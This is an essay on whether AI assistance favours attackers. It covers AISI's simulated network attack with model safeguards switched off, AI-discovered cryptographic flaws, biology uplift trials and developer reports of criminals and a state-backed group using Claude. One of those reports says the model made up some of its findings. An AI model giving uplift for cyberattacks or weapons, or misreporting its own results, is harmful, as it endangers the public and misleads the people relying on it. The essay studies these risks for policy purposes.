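AISI had reported only in April that, for the first time, a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Nobody was using AI to defend the network either, so the result measures only what AI can do for an attacker. The owner of a similar network could pay the same $168 to look for the way in before an attacker did.

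After finding a weakness, defenders still have to fix it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports Chismon's reason, which is that automated tools do well with a clear signal of success. An attack gives one because it either works or doesn't, but defence often has none. Defenders also make their changes on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off the staff's remote access and cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Attackers don't mind causing disruption, but defenders have to avoid it, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it.

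AI helps defenders most where no live system is at risk. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends using AI to check code for weaknesses before release. Software makers have also been fixing existing products at record rates. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but he still warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now discover and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale.

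A patch protects only those who install it. In May 2025 the NCSC said that attackers were exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure, and it expected AI to shorten that time further. Some old equipment may never receive a patch. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment at scale.

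Attacks so far have been less dramatic than the Zero Energy result. In September 2026 observers had seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in repairs. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but none of the weaknesses involved were new. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the agency thought they gave typical attackers no new kind of capability. It partly blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI systems, which a developer's refusals may do little to stop.

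NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. In the break-even formula, that means a higher h with roughly the same m. But m is hard to estimate too, as the RUSI figure shows. If hostile states carry out three-quarters of the attacks on British infrastructure, we can't learn much about the attackers from the proportion of malicious people among a chatbot's ordinary users.

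On this evidence, AI currently helps attackers more than it helps organisations that are slow to repair their systems or cannot repair them. Software makers who can test and fix their own code before release may well gain more than attackers do. The balance therefore varies across the field, and even a large improvement in finding flaws will not protect people who cannot fix them.

### The weaknesses in encryption

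Encryption is a severe case of slow repair. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had on its own discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and their statement excludes the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

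In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the American government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break or only weaken them. He distinguishes the nonpublic findings from work that Anthropic had already published on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. The National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the American government's most sensitive networks, uses one of those algorithms and has announced no plans to abandon it.

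An ordinary software flaw may need one patch, but a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method means replacing that method everywhere people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may find it harder. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warns some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure later. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Moving to a new standard can't protect information they have already copied.

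Yet in this case the finders warned the defenders first. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Whether the warning came early enough depends on whether the world can switch to new methods before a hostile group finds the same weaknesses. If the switch takes two years and the group needs three, the discovery has made everyone safer. If the group needs only one, it will have a year in which it can attack systems that still use the old methods. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests that anyone with a comparable model might not need long. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, although without the warning hardly anyone would hurry to switch.

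Anthropic and OpenAI use the episode to argue against slowing this kind of research. They write that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies would gain from a policy that let them continue, but their argument is sound, because the weaknesses would still have been there for someone else to find if they had stopped. It supports letting people who will report a flaw look for it, but not offering the same help to everybody. The companies seem to agree, since they are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

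The order in which people get a capability can therefore matter more than whether it favours attack or defence in the abstract. A head start of a few months helps a defender who can finish the repair in that time, but it helps much less in biology, where a vaccine has to pass trials and then reach millions of people. The smallpox programme took ten years even though doctors had had a vaccine since the eighteenth century. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's power to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. For that to help in an outbreak, AI would have to speed up trials and delivery as well as discovery.

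## Who gains most from AI assistance

Persson and Savulescu's argument holds only if new capability reaches the few people who would misuse it. AI assistants would give few new people the means of mass killing if they mainly helped well-run laboratories work faster, but could give those means to a very large number if they mainly helped beginners. The case for waiting therefore depends on who gains as well as on the average gain.

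AI assistance may help novices more than experts, individuals more than organisations, and malicious users more than benign ones. These are separate questions, because most novices are harmless and some people who have tried to use biological weapons had scientific training. Researchers have mostly studied novices, who are easier to recruit and to compare with one another.

### How researchers measure uplift

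In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. One group can use an AI assistant and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit. Ideally, the graders don't know which group each participant is in.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than people who don't. Researchers also need a control group, since people can learn a great deal from a search engine. If 30 of 100 people succeed with an assistant and 25 of 100 succeed without one, AI accounts for about five of the 30 successes. Researchers set the task and the standard of success in advance so that they can't pick a measure afterwards on which AI happened to help.

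*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends using tasks that hardly anyone can finish without AI, because AI can't raise the success rate much if nearly everyone in the control group already succeeds. But when few people succeed in either group, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. They worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory where nobody taught them the techniques. Of the 153, 77 chosen at random had access to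 the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Three core tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio, which divides performance with AI by performance with ordinary tools, is therefore 0.79. Only one more person succeeded without AI than with it, a difference chance could easily explain, so the ratio is weak evidence that AI held people back.

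The trial also included a warm-up task and a final measurement task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports higher completion rates for the AI group on four of the five tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
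| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (final task) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a difference that met the threshold. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. They estimated, after seeing the data, that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

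The trial's designers planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

Five beginners in the control group completed the core tasks using only the internet, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. If one beginner in 15 can do such work without AI, inexperience was never a complete barrier. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. Completing all three tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project, let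 alone make a dangerous virus.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests uplift but is too small to establish it. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't reflect what beginners can do without expert help.

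### Why AI helps more on a computer

Novices gain far more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it.

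With AI, the novices' success rate rose about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The design was also less strict than Active Site's. Ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, while 47 with programming experience did the coding and design tasks under only one of these conditions.

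Experts had taken four of the eight tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, compared with 22 per cent for the experts. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did against the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It is also weak evidence of what the novices themselves contributed. On a molecular biology test, where the experts stayed ahead, a model working alone scored 49 per cent and novices using AI scored 25. Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio is therefore about 0.5, meaning the novices with AI scored about half as much as the model alone. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

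On such a test, a novice could act like Nyholm's man with the earpiece, who knows little about Go and relays a program's moves. A novice has fewer chances to do that in a laboratory, where someone has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that text describes badly. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because professionals see a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

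Poor use of the models may partly explain this. Two-fifths of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 had finished, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials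 along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implies. People who planned well may also have been more skilled at the bench, so correct advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41 per cent. Still, part of the barrier was a mistake by the models, which developers can correct more easily than they can give beginners practical skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The control group's success at growing cells fits this argument, but its low success rate on the other core tasks fits it less well.

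### What newer models change

All these trials used models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. Active Site plans to repeat its trial but does not appear to have published results from a repeat with 2026 models.

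Newer trials of written plans show larger gains. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview, which it assessed in April 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that participants in the virology trial scored an average of 0.27 out of 1 without AI and 0.68 with the model working as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. The uplift ratio was therefore about 2.5. Plans made with the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier Anthropic model. A plan with four critical failures would probably not work, though a capable user might find and fix them.

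R&D World reports that Anthropic has since judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to make biological or chemical weapons. That judgment is a reason for precaution, but it doesn't measure how many such people would succeed. New models also aren't always much better at biology than earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model remained highly capable on biology tests, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

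Results from mid-2025 are therefore not grounds for reassurance about the assistants of December 2026. Newer evidence suggests that uplift has grown, but that evidence comes from written plans, benchmarks and old transcripts. Nobody can yet quantify how much more a beginner would achieve in the lab with a current model.

### Why expert uplift may matter more

A model that gives novices little uplift in a trial may still be more dangerous in the hands of experts. Experts know what to ask, recognise bad advice and can already do the practical work, so a model may remove their last obstacle long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. If governments waited for novices to succeed before acting, experts might already have had the help they needed.

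The limited evidence gives this objection some support. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but it had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so its participants differed too little to test the idea properly.

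Novices have numbers on their side. Suppose that there are 100 million novices and 100,000 experts, and that one person in 10 million in either group is willing to attempt mass killing. The expected number of willing people is then ten among the novices and 0.01 among the experts. Now suppose that a willing novice would succeed one time in 100,000 and a willing expert one time in 100:

Novices: 10 × 1/100,000 = 0.0001 expected successes

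Experts: 0.01 × 1/100 = 0.0001 expected successes

On these invented figures, the two groups are equally dangerous, and multiplying either group's chance of success by ten would add the same risk. But an expert who already succeeds one time in 100 can improve at most a hundredfold, while a novice can improve up to a hundred-thousandfold. Expert uplift is therefore likely to matter sooner, though novice uplift could eventually matter much more. The assumption that experts and novices are equally willing to attack is also doubtful. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people.

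Expert uplift is harder to measure than novice uplift. One of the Active Site trial's designers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. Experts are scarce, and they differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could address this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it. They would also need to define success for work that nobody has done before, and to supervise research that might itself be dangerous.

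A laboratory or a state already has equipment, money and specialists who can check a model's advice, so AI may make it faster without giving it new abilities. An individual may gain more new abilities but still have nowhere to use them. Active Site provided everything an individual would have had to buy or build, so its results are a better guide to what a new recruit could do in a well-equipped group than to what someone could do at home.

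Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows why groups between these extremes matter. It had money, premises and members with scientific degrees, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. Such a group has already solved many of the problems an assistant can't solve, and may lack only the knowledge an assistant can provide. Persson and Savulescu's second claim covers small groups as well as individuals, and on this evidence small groups deserve more attention than they get in the novice trials.

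### What forecasters concluded from the trial

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. They may have underestimated how hard their own techniques are for beginners, though 17 people are too few to be sure.

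The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Parry and colleagues then asked what it would imply if a future trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in novices' success would only roughly double the risk because trained people can also cause outbreaks, by accident or design, and a novice who has the skill still needs a motive, materials and somewhere to work.

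The median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was that only 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed. The forecasters had just learned that they had been too optimistic about AI, and they may have overcorrected. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings are a reason to expect a higher figure, and Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect. Even so, doubling a small risk can matter greatly. If the annual risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, the expected toll rises by 400 deaths a year.

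### Gains in ordinary work

The same assistants also help people with harmless work, where less skilled workers have often gained most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so beginners probably picked up the best agents' habits from its suggestions.

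A tutoring experiment suggests that AI can also pass on skills that experts find hard to explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novices without special training gave clearly worse responses to students than experts did. Other novices studied guidance that a language model had drawn from experts' practice, and they did about as well as the experts, at least during a brief exercise. The best version of this guidance narrowed the gap more than the experts' own best explanations did.

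This levelling effect helps new support agents, but it may help an incompetent poisoner less. An AI support assistant is trained on thousands of recorded successes, and its user finds out within minutes whether a suggestion worked. Hardly any comparable record exists of successful mass killings, and someone who attempts one may get no useful feedback until it fails. We should expect more levelling in common crimes such as fraud, where examples are plentiful and results come quickly.

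Studies of programmers show that gains on one task can shrink before they reach the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The other stages of producing software had not sped up as much as writing code. Neither finding shows whether weaker or stronger programmers gained more. Both suggest that an organisation has to change how it reviews and releases work before it gets the full benefit.

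But access to an assistant doesn't help everyone. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The estimated losses were larger for students who were first in their family to attend university. These students may have replaced useful study with the tutor. Students have to be able to do the work later without help. A worker with an assistant needs only a good result today, and a would-be attacker may likewise not care about learning anything as long as the assistant stays available.

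The break-even ratio between harm from malicious users and good from benign users depends on these ordinary gains. If AI helps inexperienced people most, a general delay would hold back malicious novices, but it would also deny the largest gains to the far greater number of benign novices, such as new support agents.

### Who actually misuses assistants

No trial groups participants by intention, because researchers can't ethically recruit people who intend to kill. They instead pay volunteers by the hour to do harmless tasks. A determined attacker might work harder than a volunteer, ask other people for help under a false pretext and spend years on the project instead of eight weeks. But the attacker would also have to work in secret, buy materials without arousing suspicion and get past a model's safeguards, which Active Site had switched off. The trials could therefore overestimate or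 underestimate how much AI helps malicious users.

Developers have reported real cases of criminals using AI, mostly for computer crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described one who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Another used it to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this seller could not have built working malware without the model. The report also described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, although they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. In these cases, AI seems to have given people an ability they lacked, as Persson and Savulescu's argument requires, though the harm was far smaller than mass killing.

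Organisations misuse assistants too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but some of its findings were made up, so the group had to check them. A state-backed group could presumably have carried out such attacks with its own staff, so it mainly gained speed and scale. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) similarly found that the offenders OpenAI had caught were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new kinds of attack.

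Cases involving biology or poison are rarer and harder to interpret. The users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 over possible weapons work were scientists, which fits the view that trained people deserve the most attention. But the North Carolina woman accused of contaminating food would have needed no such training. No court has yet decided whether she did it or how much ChatGPT contributed.

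These reports can't replace a trial, because each company describes only the offenders it caught and chose to write about. Competent offenders may escape notice, and people who run open-weight models privately never appear. The reports also lack a control group. When Anthropic judges that someone could not have written malware alone, it infers this from the person's conversations, since nobody can observe what they would have done with a search engine.

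The reports also don't give the share of users who are malicious, which is needed to calculate the break-even ratio. They list notable cases, but not how many other users a company investigated or how many offenders it missed. Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how many accounts they reviewed, how many they confirmed as malicious, and how far each offender had got before asking a model for help. The last detail would be especially useful, because someone who already has a working plan and asks for a faster version gains much less than someone who starts with only a wish to do harm.

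## What value improvement is and whether better thinking supplies it

Uplift trials measure what people can do with AI assistance. If capability had to wait for better values, someone would also have to decide what better values are, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think the idea of waiting is confused, because helping people think better already makes them morally better.

### Accounts of moral enhancement

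Suppose Maria takes a drug and starts giving more money to a malaria charity. When friends ask why, she can only say that she feels like it. Whether the drug has morally enhanced her depends on what counts as moral enhancement.

If only conduct counts, someone who starts paying for mosquito nets without thinking hard about global poverty has improved morally. The children who sleep under the nets are as safe as if she had. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow expects this to satisfy people who judge actions by their consequences, but it doesn't satisfy him. He points out that sedative gas can stop someone from completing an assault, and hardly anyone would call that moral enhancement.

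*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (Ahlskog, 2017) proposes a minimal account of moral enhancement that could fit most ethical systems. An intervention counts if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in one situation, without making them less likely to do so in another situation or towards someone else. In Ahlskog's model, people divide a limited resource such as money, time or effort between themselves, their family and friends, and everyone else, according to how much they care about each. Maria may fail this test, because her donations could reduce what she spends on her family and friends.

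A simple way to put numbers on the model is to make each share proportional to the strength of the motive. Suppose Maria has $1,000 a month to spend, and her concern for herself, her family and strangers has strengths of 6, 3 and 1.

| | Herself | Family | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | $600 | $300 | $100 |
| Concern for strangers doubles | $545 | $273 | $182 |
| Self-interest halves | $429 | $429 | $143 |
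| Budget doubles, motives unchanged | $1,200 | $600 | $200 |

If the drug doubles her concern for strangers, her family loses $27 a month, and by Ahlskog's definition the drug has not enhanced her. If it halves her self-interest instead, her family and the charity both gain. Ahlskog therefore recommends reducing self-interest rather than increasing sympathy.

Maria more easily meets Douglas's definition, which asks only for better motives overall. A new desire to help would normally count, and she doesn't have to explain it. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) widens the definition to cover better motives *or* behaviour, so she could qualify on her donations alone. He discusses a case much like hers, an intervention that gives him "a powerful desire to give money to charity", and admits that such a desire might restrict his freedom. He contrasts it with interventions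 that remove an obstacle, such as a drug to weaken the bias of a judge who knows that his racist upbringing still inclines him to sentence African-American defendants more harshly. That drug would help the judge do what he already believes is right, whereas Maria's may have given her an urge unconnected with anything she believes.

Persson and Savulescu take the core moral dispositions to be altruism and a sense of justice. Altruism includes imagining what it is like to be someone else and caring that they feel good and don't suffer. Maria is altruistic in this sense if she now cares about the children, but not if she has merely acquired a compulsion to donate. Her donations give little evidence about her sense of justice, which concerns things like feeling gratitude, guilt and anger in the right proportion.

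A real drug might not direct her concern towards distant children. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism and the sense of justice have biological bases that respond to drugs such as oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. But Ahlskog cites research suggesting that oxytocin increases cooperation only within a person's own group and may increase spite towards outsiders.

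Persson and Savulescu have also described moral enhancement in terms of resolve. In a passage quoted in *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on AI moral advisers, they require it to strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what they think they morally ought to do. By that standard, the drug enhances Maria only if she already thought she ought to give. The standard is dangerous by itself, because resolve improves people only if their beliefs about right and wrong are roughly sound. As Douglas notes, Heinrich Himmler believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews, and more resolve would have made him worse.

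Maria fares worst on Harris's account. He describes ethical expertise as being better at knowing the good and at understanding what is likely to bring it about, and the drug has taught her nothing. He also insists, in a passage quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, that people who claim to act morally must be ready to give a reasoned defence, and that "I just felt like it" is never enough. This seems too strict, because plenty of kind people could not defend their kindness in an argument.

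Sparrow offers a better test, which is whether people act for the right reasons. He distinguishes getting them to do so from changing what they do or what they feel, and complains that Persson and Savulescu conflate the three. Whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing once, but it would give them the same courage in a bad cause. A person who acts for the right reasons would act differently if those reasons were absent. Suppose a newspaper reveals that the director of Maria's charity has been stealing donations. If she switches to an honest malaria charity, she is responding to the children's need, even though she can't put it into words. If she keeps giving to the same charity, she isn't. Some followers of Kant would also want her to recognise and endorse the reason.

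Conduct matters most in deciding whether to wait, because someone who is harmless for a poor reason is still harmless. But a new capability puts people in situations they have never faced, where a record of good conduct is a weak guide. Sparrow's test is about how people would respond if their circumstances changed, which is closer to what policymakers need to know when setting policy on capability.

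### Whether capability and values can be separated

Harris doubts that moral enhancement needs its own programme. He argues that racial prejudice probably rests on false beliefs about a group, or on reckless generalising from a few cases, and is unlikely to be a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He considers education and better reasoning the obvious remedy for both errors. He believes that education, legislation, public disapproval and the growth of knowledge have dramatically reduced racism over the past hundred years, without biological help.

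Part of that list doesn't support Harris, because laws and public disapproval can change what prejudiced people do without changing what they believe. He himself writes that the main problem is racist behaviour rather than racist belief. Better thinking may have contributed to the decline, but we can't tell from his history how much was due to it and how much to social pressure.

Douglas also takes up the comparison with spiders, pointing out that therapists can treat a fear of spiders by exposing patients to more and more spider-like things, without correcting any false belief about how poisonous spiders are. Painkillers likewise relieve pain without removing its cause. Douglas cites studies in which automatic racial bias was uncorrelated with belief in racial stereotypes and appeared to involve different systems in the brain. Psychologists have since argued over how well tests of automatic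 bias predict behaviour, so those studies are weaker support than they once seemed, but his argument about treatment doesn't depend on them.

Carter and Gordon object, more ambitiously, that capability and values overlap too much for anyone to hold back one while promoting the other. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions, and Matilda, who is good at science but copies a newspaper columnist's advice on how to live without asking why any of it might be true. Both know a great deal, but Derek lacks practical wisdom (knowing how to live well) and Matilda lacks theoretical wisdom (a deep understanding of things that matter). They also argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, because nobody can live well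 without some idea of how to, and most writers on the subject hold that a wise person can't be wicked. Anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement, properly understood, is therefore already aiming at some moral improvement.

Moral improvement may also depend on changing how people think. Being moral involves emotions such as compassion and gratitude, and many philosophers think that emotions contain judgements. Martha Nussbaum goes further, holding that being angry with someone simply is judging that they have wronged you. If so, nobody could improve people's moral emotions without changing their thinking. Carter and Gordon conclude that Persson and Savulescu's recommendation loses its basis.

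Better thinking supplies value improvement only if "cognitive enhancement" means something that includes wisdom. A drug can keep a chemist alert all night without making her wiser, and an assistant can tell a poisoner the toxic dose without making him wiser. If we stopped calling such help cognitive enhancement, the poisoner would be just as dangerous. Carter and Gordon say they are not claiming that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement, but it would have to be nearly sufficient for the danger to disappear. Their point about emotions has a similar limit. Even if anger is a judgement, someone can become much better at virology without judging more fairly who has wronged them. Gordon and Ragonese later proposed that people receive cognitive enhancement only after agreeing to moral enhancement, which requires being able to tell the two apart.

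The objection does work against a blanket delay of everything that improves thinking, because such a delay would hold back some enhancements that make people behave better. Carter and Gordon suggest dropping the two categories and asking of each enhancement how likely it is to achieve its purpose, whether it would encourage people to treat one another better or worse, and whether it makes the creation or use of destructive technology more likely. These questions suit AI assistants well because the same system may help a user understand an estranged brother and help with dangerous virology, and a developer can try to restrict only the virology.

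Research on intelligence gives Harris only modest support. Ahlskog reports that some studies find a modest to moderate link between intelligence and helping other people, while others find none. One study found that more intelligent people gave better help but did not help more often. Ahlskog's model would predict this, because it treats mental energy as part of the budget that people divide. When Maria's budget doubles and her motives stay the same, strangers get twice as much. Someone with no concern for strangers still gives them nothing, however large the budget, and someone who hates them has more to use against them.

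### Knowing the good and doing it

Persson and Savulescu also reply to Harris that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. More knowledge can't remedy it, because in such cases people already know what they should do. Harris agrees that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should, although he attributes this partly to our having many purposes besides being good.

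Persson and Savulescu accept that understanding why racism is false helps against it, but they don't think this removes all of people's hostility to outsiders. They suspect that anti-racism is often superficial and gives way when resources run short, and they cite the violence of the 1990s in Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Their other example is hormone treatment that lowers paedophiles' sex drive and so reduces the risk that they will abuse children. They argue that no cognitive enhancement works as well. They would accept cognitive means if these were enough, because what matters to them is that people improve in time.

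This reply works well where ordinary people's failings cause the damage. Many people believe they should fly less or give more to the poor, but don't. The reply applies much less to the few who might commit mass murder. Someone who spends years preparing an attack doesn't lack willpower, and weakness of will may stop some others from carrying out their plans. Such people need different aims, and it is unclear whether more resolve or more intelligence would change the aims they have. Aum Shinrikyo's members included science graduates, and the group still released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

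Ahlskog offers his proposals for problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, where many slightly selfish choices add up to great harm. The proposals assume that people already have some concern for others. He says they can't deal with the few people who might use weapons of mass destruction, and that those people would need some other intervention. So even a large and worthwhile general improvement in values might not make AI assistance any safer in the hands of those few.

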